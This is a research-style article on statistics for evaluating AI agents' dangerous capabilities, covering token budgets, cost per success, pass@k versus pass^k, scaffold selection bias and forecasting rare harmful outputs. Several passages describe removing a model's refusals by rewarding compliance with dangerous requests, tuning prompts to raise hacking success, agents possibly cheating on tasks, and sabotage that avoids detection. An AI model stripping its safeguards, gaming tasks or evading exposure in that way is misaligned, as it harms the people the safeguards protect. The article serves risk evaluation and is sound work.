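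Larger budgets also made progress look faster, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. On the hacking exercises, the 80% time horizon of the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A doubling time of eight months, for example, would shorten to five (author's calculation).

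The cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's hacking exercises and METR's software tasks, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens (author's calculation from AISI's fitted exponents). A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models have most of their advantage. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

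### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator can use 50 million tokens on one long run or on 25 runs of 2 million each. A long run lets the agent build on what it has learned and fix its mistakes. Short runs give it fresh starts, which help if it tends to commit early to a bad plan.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an article on joint work with Irregular, warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. Suppose an agent has these success rates on one task, and a run costs $1 with a 2-million-token cap and $25 with a 50-million-token cap. The cap then changes every statistic (author's calculations).

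| Statistic | Cap of 2 million tokens | Cap of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per run | 5% | 30% |
| At least one success in ten runs | 40% | 97% |
| Success on both of two runs | 0.25% | 9% |
| Expected cost per success | $20 | $83 |
| Chance of at least one success for $25 | 72% | 30% |

The agent looks more dangerous with the higher cap on the first three rows and less dangerous on the last two. If a developer set the threshold at a 20% success rate, the agent would cross it only with the higher cap, but if the threshold was a cost per success below $50, the agent would cross it only with the lower cap.

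Short runs cost less per success here because the agent can sometimes finish within 2 million tokens, but on many tasks it can't. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies within a fairly narrow range. Runs that stop well short of that range almost always fail, however many there are. If the success rate at the lower cap were 0.1% instead of 5%, 25 short runs would have only a 2.5% chance of at least one success, and the cost per success would be $1,000 (author's calculation). The pass@k formula can't correct for this because it takes the success rate at the chosen cap as given.

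McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. At the full budget, the ten runs did better on average on all five main tests. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten runs did better only once the total reached 23 million to 30 million tokens, because below that each run was too short. Newer models gained less from the split, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with a single long run.

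The advantage of a long run can also fade. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on tasks scored by solution quality. Long runs improved faster than repeated independent attempts at first, but eventually gained no more from each additional token than fresh attempts would. The researchers use that point to decide how to divide a fixed budget into runs.

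Cost per success is high when the cap is very low, because almost no runs succeed. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one agent passed 1 of 48 runs with a cap of 115,000 output tokens, often using them all before it had written anything. Doubling the cap raised its result to 32 of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell by a factor of eight to fourteen across the two hardware setups tested. When the cap is very high, cost per success rises again because much of the money is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends measuring cost per success at several caps to find its lowest point.

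### How falling prices overturn verdicts

A verdict based on cost becomes outdated as prices fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

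At that rate, Irregular's $965 challenge would cost about $74 per success after one year and less than $6 after two (author's calculation). But Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a level of performance to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table shows how long a task's cost would take to fall to $1,000 per success if each rate held steady (author's calculations).

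| Cost per success when tested | At 4.7-fold a year | At 13-fold a year | At 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| $10,000 | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| $100,000 | 36 months | 22 months | 13 months |

A developer that tests once a year and worries about attackers with $1,000 would therefore need the cost per success to be at least $13,000 on the day of the test, assuming the 13-fold rate (author's calculation). Otherwise, the task could become affordable to those attackers before the next test, even if the developer's model never changed.

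The 13-fold figure comes from questions and games, so it may not hold for long hacking tasks. Estimates also differ between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Erol and colleagues' finding that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. New flagship models don't always lower the cost. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 solved more long attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. But Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

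### Money spent before calling a task unsolved

Falling prices make no difference to a task an agent can never solve, so "unsolved" is a stronger verdict than "expensive". Irregular argues that evaluators should state how much they spent before giving up, including spending on running the model and on providing tools or human help. A complex task that is still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one the evaluator abandoned after $2.

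After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is close to 3/n, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. Spending $2 without a success rules out only costs per success below about 67 cents, while spending $10,000 rules out those below about $3,300. To show that a task costs more than $1,000 per success, an evaluator has to spend about $3,000 on it without a success (author's calculations).

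This limit applies only to the cap and scaffold that the evaluator used. A thousand failed runs at $10 each reveal little about what one $10,000 run would achieve. The evaluator therefore needs to report the number of runs, the cap on each, and how many runs reached that cap. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback ended because the agent ran out of tokens. On HealthBench none did, because the agent always began repeating its answers first.

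The evaluator should also report whether the score was still rising at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measure this over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Irregular measures growth in an agent's score in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and treats anything below one point as weak. An agent that scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million is still gaining 10 points per tenfold increase (author's calculation), so its failures may be due to the token cap. Irregular also suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

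## Success on every attempt

Retries help an attacker who needs one success, but they don't help a company whose agent has already refunded the wrong customer. For work of that kind, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then for a single task:

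probability that all k attempts succeed = p^k

Models A and B, which tie on pass@1, are far apart here too, but in the opposite order from pass@k (author's calculations).

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (always solves five of ten tasks) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B (solves every task half the time) | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In τ-bench, the agent works as a customer-service clerk for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by a second language model and changes orders or bookings in a database. A run passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything required. The customer makes the same request in every run but words it differently, so pass^k, the chance of passing all k runs, also measures how well the agent handles different phrasings. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, passed 61%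 of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts.

### Estimating pass^k from n runs

The estimator mirrors the one for pass@k. For n runs with c successes, it is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 17%.

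The formula is unbiased, but ten runs are too few for k = 8. The table shows what an evaluator would report for an agent with a true success rate of 80% (author's calculations).

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |

These estimates average 17%, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Doubling the runs to 20 reduces the standard error to 18 points, and averaging over 100 similar tasks with ten runs each reduces it to 3 points (author's calculations, using Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance formula).

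*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulations, uses the same example of eight successes in ten and concludes that there is only a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. That figure is much too definite, because with only ten runs the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends from 44% to 97%, which puts pass^8 between 0.2% and 82% (author's calculation).

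Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. The shortcut gives 17% in this example, but it would average 29% over many evaluations of the agent with the 80% success rate (author's calculation). The equivalent shortcut for pass@k underestimates pass@k, so an evaluator who uses both will make agents look more consistent than they are.

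A perfect record can mislead just as a record of no successes can. Ten successes in ten runs give a pass^k estimate of 100% for every k up to ten, but the 95% lower limit on the success rate is 74%. At that rate, the chance that all ten runs succeed (pass^10) is 5% (author's calculation).

When every attempt must succeed, scoring errors work against the agent. If a check wrongly fails 1% of good runs, it lowers pass@1 by at most one point but can lower pass^100 from 100% to 37%. In APEX-Agents, the test of banking, consulting and law tasks, a language model grades each run against about four criteria, and the run must meet them all. Vidgen and colleagues found that this grader wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that human experts considered met. If such mistakes were independent, an agent that did a four-criterion task perfectly every time would have a 54% chance of passing all eight runs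 (author's calculations). The chance would be higher if the mistakes were concentrated on a few criteria.

### Averaging over tasks

The evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, as with pass@k. Raising GPT-4o's average success rate of 61% on the shop tasks to the eighth power gives about 2%, but its actual pass^8 was just under 25%.

A simpler case shows why the two calculations differ. Suppose an agent solves one task every time and another 20% of the time. Its average success rate is 60%, and 0.6^8 is 1.7%. But pass^8 is 100% for the first task and almost zero for the second, so the true pass^8 across both is 50% (author's calculations). Averaging first treats the failures as if they were spread evenly over both tasks, when they all occur on one. The two calculations agree only if every task has the same success rate, as with model B.

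Real agents are often consistent on some tasks and erratic on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

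If these thirds reflect the true success rates, then:

pass@k = 1/3 + 1/3 × (average chance of at least one success on the mixed tasks)

pass^k = 1/3 + 1/3 × (average chance of k successes in a row on the mixed tasks)

As k grows, the chance of solving a mixed task at least once approaches 1, and the chance of solving it every time approaches 0. Pass@k therefore approaches two thirds and pass^k approaches one third. Most of the change happens in the first few attempts. If GPT-5 solves each mixed task half the time, its pass@1 is 50%, its pass@5 is 66% and its pass^5 is 34% (author's calculations).

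The limits are less certain for large k, because "always" means in every run, and METR now makes six runs per task. An agent with a 95% success rate on a task has a 74% chance of succeeding in all six runs, but only an 8% chance of succeeding in all 50 if it makes 50 runs. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 74% chance of failing all six runs, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 (author's calculations). With many more attempts, pass^k could fall well below one third and pass@k could rise well above two thirds.

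### Results from repeated runs

A model's overall test score can be fairly steady even when its results on individual tasks are not. In the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, overall scores varied by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repeats, because lucky and unlucky runs largely cancelled out. The variation within tasks was much larger. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, a gap of 37.4 points. Devstral-2, a larger programming model, averaged 63.5% with another scaffold and had a gap of 27.1 points, from 76.2% to 49.1%.

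The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between pass@k and pass^k, but both of these examples exceed it. The results section gives the same figure as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. A reader who relied on the introduction would underestimate how much the choice of statistic matters.

The full results for APEX-Agents, with eight runs per task, show the same pattern on office work.

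| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

These tasks aren't dangerous, but if they were and a developer had set a threshold of 10%, all eight agents would cross it on pass@8, six on pass@1 and two on pass^8.

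Vidgen and colleagues infer from the agents' stable ranking as k increases that they differ little in consistency. The pass^8 ranking is close to the pass@1 ranking, but this is a weak test of consistency because rankings don't show how far each agent's score falls. Gemini 3 Flash's pass^8 is more than half its pass@1, Gemini 3 Pro's is about a third, and Kimi K2 Thinking's is less than a tenth (author's calculation).

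When k equals the number of runs, pass@k minus pass^k is the share of tasks with mixed results. That share is 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it can be much higher. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 runs per task. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Its results were therefore mixed on 78% of the tasks, which makes it similar to model B.

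The pass^k statistic can magnify a difference between models. On the same test, Claude Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by 9 points on pass@1 (66.5% against 57.4%) and by 30 points on pass^20 (47.5% against 17.6%).

### Variation between and within tasks

How precise such averages are depends on whether the variation lies between tasks or within them. Milletarì and Kundu, who reanalyzed some of the same business results, treat an evaluation as a hierarchy. A scenario, such as a bank's support desk, contains many tasks, and each task has many runs. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large pool and runs each one N times, then:

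variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

The variance between tasks is the variance of their true success rates, and the variance within a task with true success rate p is p(1 − p). Extra runs per task reduce only the within-task term, while extra tasks reduce both.

A common mistake is to count every run as if it were a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with an average score of 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they kept the runs grouped by task and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 runs. If a developer had set its threshold at 55%, the pooled calculation would seem to rule out a breach, because its 95% confidence interval ends at 53%. The correct interval extends to 63% (author's calculations).

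The same reasoning applies to pass^k, with each task's p^k in place of its success rate.

### Other measures of consistency

An agent can score low on pass^k by failing often or by being erratic. Some researchers have proposed measures of consistency alone.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* uses the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure from measurement science:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + average variance within a task)

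This measure is 1 if each task gives the same result on every attempt, and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate, so that results differ only by chance. The study found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of passing a task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The table applies both measures to five imaginary agents (author's calculations).

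| Agent | pass@1 | pass^10 | ICC | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 50% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| A third always solved, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half always solved, half solved half the time | 75% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Never solves anything | 0% | 0% | undefined | 1 |

The last row shows that an agent can be perfectly consistent and completely incapable. The fourth row matters more for safety. Suppose a new version of model A still solves its five tasks every time and now solves the other five half the time. It is at least as capable on every task, but both consistency measures fall sharply and pass^10 hardly moves. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* advises developers who replace one component of an agent system to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. That may be sensible for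 product developers, but an evaluator who followed it here would dismiss a large increase in capability.

Measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With that many runs, model B's measured outcome consistency would average 0.2, although its true value is 0, because a few coin tosses rarely split evenly (author's calculation).

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues group under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The other consistency measures cover whether the agent takes the same kinds of action in each run, and in the same order, and how much its costs vary. Robustness covers changes in the wording of a request, tool failures and changes in data formats. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how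 often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models released over about two years, using GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The models' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability, and outcome consistency remained low. The models tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which they attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. The formula for outcome consistency may also contribute, since a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time sees its score on that task drop from 1 to 0.

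### How a low pass^k can hide a dangerous capability

If the ten tasks were the steps of an attack, and the attacker had to complete them all with up to ten tries at each, model B would have a 99% chance of completing the attack. Model A would have no chance, because it would always fail five of the steps. Yet model A has a pass^10 of 50% and model B has a pass^10 of 0.1% (author's calculations). A developer that used pass^10 to decide which model needed stronger safeguards would wrongly choose model A.

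Qwen3.8-27B's results show that the problem also occurs with real models. If the 507 business tasks were hacking tasks, it would be accurate to report either that the model reliably solves 11% of them or that it can solve 89% of them within 20 tries. The 89% figure would be the relevant one for an attacker who can retry and recognize success.

The choice of k can change the verdict. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 77%, a pass^10 of 60% and a pass^50 of 8%. It falls below a 50% threshold once k reaches 14 (author's calculations). An evaluator who chooses k after seeing the results can make a highly capable agent look safe, so k should be based on the threat model.

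Faults in the test environment also lower pass^3 more than pass@3. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) made some of the services their agents relied on return errors or respond slowly. As the share of affected calls rose from 0% to 60%, pass@3 barely changed for the three models tested, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resilient of the three, but its pass^3 still fell from 71% to 57%, while its pass@3 fell only from 81% to 77% (author's calculation for the last figure). An attacker with a more stable connection than the evaluator's would have a more reliable agent than the evaluation reported.

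Low reliability may also be temporary. Milletarì and Kundu found that the extra training raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1 and its estimated pass^5 and pass^20, but hardly changed its pass@20. Among 104 banking support tasks, the success rate rose on 69, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Someone with a copy of a model's weights could attempt similar training on dangerous tasks, so the model's original pass^k is a poor guide to what that person could eventually do with it.

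### When pass^k is the right number

Pass^k is the right statistic when one failure ruins the outcome, or when nobody will notice a failure in time to try again. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming agents for business software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because success after retries doesn't match how people are expected to use the agents. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid-looking changes to the records, so a user would have no obvious reason to try again.

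The more independently an agent acts, the more reliable it needs to be. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Some threats also depend on reliability, such as sabotage in which a single mistake would expose the agent.

Even then, k must match the number of times the agent has to succeed at the same task. Pass^10 is not the chance of completing ten different steps in a row. Model A has a pass^10 of 50% because it always succeeds at five of its ten tasks, but it has no chance of completing all ten because it cannot do the other five.

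Pass^k also suits safeguards, because a safeguard has to work every time an attacker tests it. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that the model refuses all 100, its pass^100 for refusing, is 37%. The attacker's pass@100, the chance that the model fails to refuse at least once, is 63% (author's calculations).

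## Worst-case success and what it is the worst over

Worst-case success is the highest success rate across the conditions an evaluator tries, so it depends on which conditions those are. The highest rate is the worst case when success is harmful, as when an attacker gets past a safeguard. An evaluator who fears that an agent can break into networks worries about the highest rate because an attacker will look for the conditions in which the agent works best. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds worries instead about the lowest rate, which it might see, perhaps, when customers word their requests badly.

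### Different sets, different maxima

Suppose an evaluator tests an imaginary agent on two tasks with two scaffolds, and makes enough runs to know the success rates.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold X | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Scaffold Y | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The evaluator could report any of these figures as the worst case (author's calculations).

| What the maximum is over | Result |
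|---|---|
| Scaffolds, using one for both tasks | 40% |
| Scaffolds, using the better one for each task | 55% |
| Scaffolds and tasks | 60% |
| Five runs per task with scaffold X | 83% |
| Five runs per task with the better scaffold for each | 98% |

If a developer set its threshold at 50%, the agent would be below it on the first figure and above it on the rest. A buyer worried about poor performance would look at the 10% instead.

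Real scaffolds can differ by more than this. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with CORE-Agent, solving 100%, so an evaluator who used a single scaffold for every model would underestimate at least one of them.

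Equal averages can also hide differences between scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. Nadgir and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks with each of two scaffolds. Choosing the better scaffold for each task would give a score between 82%, if the same tasks failed with both scaffolds, and 100%, if no task failed with both (author's calculation).

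Evaluators can also vary the prompt, the compute and the model itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imaginary attacker eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, at a cost of less than $36, to improve an agent built on a Qwen model. The attacker could allow the agent more attempts or more steps per attempt, have the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, train the model on its own successes, or have it redesign its scaffold. The agent began with a 58% success rate on 36 hacking challenges written for high school students. Rewriting the prompt helped most, and the best result was more than 40% above the starting rate, or above 81% (author's calculation).

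Part of that gain comes from retrying, since the starting figure is for one attempt and the improved figure counts a success on any of several. But rewriting the prompt worked better than repeating it unchanged, so pass@k with a fixed prompt would have understated what this attacker could do. An attacker who gets only one try at a live system could use neither method there and would have to improve the agent beforehand.

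Developers have not agreed on what to take the worst case over. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared what seven AI companies had published about their tests. For hacking challenges, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI reported pass@12. Both had tested versions of their models without safety training, but neither mentioned fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task itself.

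### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI did try such fine-tuning before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and the developer can't withdraw it later. Testing only the released version would therefore have missed much of the risk.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. One round rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero.

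The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They taught the biology version to use a web browser and trained it on expert data, including laboratory protocols into which another model, OpenAI o3, had inserted errors. They trained the hacking version on 264 challenges, used a separate set to decide when to stop training, and kept a third set, of professional difficulty, for the final test.

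They compared the results with those of human experts, o3, and open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Fine-tuning made a large difference to some biology scores. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and on most of these tests another open model already came close to it.

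The hacking version barely improved. It scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges, and neither model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried three more methods, including having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four points. They extended a fitted curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% pass@k on the professional set. They thought this many attempts would be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline, but would deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

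According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in either field, and OpenAI released the model.

The study is strong evidence about the attacker it describes, because OpenAI used its own best training methods, but weaker evidence about the most that any attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small and their scaffolds simple, and that further training on the biology texts they had filtered out might have helped. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how far below them the worst case fell.

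### METR's composite agent

The gpt-oss study took its maximum over versions of one model, whereas METR took the maximum over different agents on each task when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, in November 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes. To check whether its tasks were hard enough to measure a much better agent, it also calculated the horizon of an imaginary "composite" that performs as well on each task as the best agent for that task.

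| | All tasks | Without seven suspect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Composite agent | about 10 h | 15 h 35 min |

The seven tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent lacked. METR found them by looking only at failed runs, so removing them also raises the estimates.

METR calls the composite significantly biased upward because it picks whichever agent "got luckiest" on each task after seeing the results. Suppose ten agents each have a 30% chance of solving any task. If each agent makes one run per task, the composite averages 97%, because it counts a task as solved when any agent solves it. If each agent makes six runs per task and the composite takes the highest of the ten success rates on each task, it still averages 60%, twice each agent's true rate (author's calculations).

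Some of the composite's lead may be real, because agents have different strengths. But using those strengths in a single attempt would require knowing beforehand which agent to choose for each task. METR doubts that anyone could build an agent that performs close to the composite under that condition, and adds that some successes may have come from cheating. The composite is more relevant to an attacker who can run every agent on every task and recognize a success, but that attacker has to pay for all the runs.

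### Selection bias

Choosing one scaffold for all the tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on 20 tasks, and the agent has a 30% chance of solving each task with any of them. Each scaffold should solve six tasks on average, but the best of the ten will, by chance, solve about nine on average (46%). If the developer's threshold were 40%, a single scaffold would have a 23% chance of reaching it, but the best of ten would have a 92% chance (author's calculations).

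The bias grows with the number of scaffolds and shrinks with the number of tasks. The table shows the average top score when the true rate is always 30% (author's calculations).

| Scaffolds tried | 20 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 46% | 35% |
| 100 | 57% | 38% |

These figures assume that every task is equally hard and that results are independent. If the agent always solved the same six tasks and never solved the others, every scaffold would score 30% and none would lead by luck. Real agents fall between these two cases. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the scaffold, while the noise in a single trial was about 13 points. Some of the gap between its best and worst scaffolds could therefore be luck.

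The remedy is to choose the best scaffold on one set of tasks and then test it on fresh ones. In the example, the winner's score would fall to 30% on average. Repeating the original tasks would remove the luck of individual runs but would not show whether the scaffold suits only those tasks. Wallace and colleagues followed this principle by keeping the professional challenges for the final test.

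Nadgir and colleagues' results show that model rankings can change on new tasks. With Codex CLI at medium effort, GPT-5.3-Codex led GPT-5.2 by 97.4% to 94.9% on the original 39 tasks. On 19 tasks drawn mostly from other scientific fields, GPT-5.2 led by 100% to 89.5%. That second gap is only two tasks, so either ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

A fresh test gives an unbiased estimate for the scaffold that scored highest in the first round, but that scaffold may have beaten a better one by luck. The retested score then underestimates the worst case. It also leaves out every scaffold that nobody tried. A reported maximum can therefore be too high because of luck or too low because of weak elicitation, and adding tasks reduces only the error from luck.

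### Maxima and upper confidence limits

People also call an upper confidence limit a worst case. The limit reflects uncertainty about one success rate, whereas a maximum is the largest of several rates. If one scaffold solves 6 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 12% to 54%. If it solves 60 of 200, the interval narrows to 24% to 37% (author's calculations). More data usually lowers the upper limit, but adding conditions never lowers a maximum.

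In METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The upper end reflects uncertainty about this one model, mainly because a different set of tasks could have given a different result. The report's composite figure of 10 hours is instead a maximum over agents.

METR also gives a "worst-case" horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, which it used in judging the risk from OpenAI's next models. METR repeatedly resampled its data, estimated the current horizon and its growth rate each time, and projected the horizon forward, assuming that OpenAI might already have had a comparable model 60 days earlier. The worst case is the 97.5th percentile of these projections, so it is an upper limit on a forecast that assumes the trend continues. METR says a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing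 power could break the trend.

### Rare behavior at deployment scale

A maximum can also be over everything users will ever ask a model. If a model does something harmful once in a million uses, the chance that it does so at least once in ten million uses is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 = 99.995%

A test with a thousand samples would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the behavior. If a million samples produced no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about three in a million, or 30 failures in ten million uses (author's calculations).

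OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) shows the accuracy and limits of direct measurement. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model and counts the bad responses. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Behavior at that limit would still occur about 50 times in ten million messages (author's calculation).

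Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to extrapolate further. Repeated sampling of one query usually shows that the model gives a harmful answer with some small probability p, even if most of its answers are refusals. They call p the query's elicitation probability and forecast the highest value among many more queries than they test:

1. Estimate p for each test query.
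2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. The table shows a forecast from 1,000 imaginary test queries with a factor of 0.6 (author's calculations).

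| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 8% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 22% |

No test query here works more than 0.1% of the time, but the forecast is that one query in a million would work more than 20% of the time.

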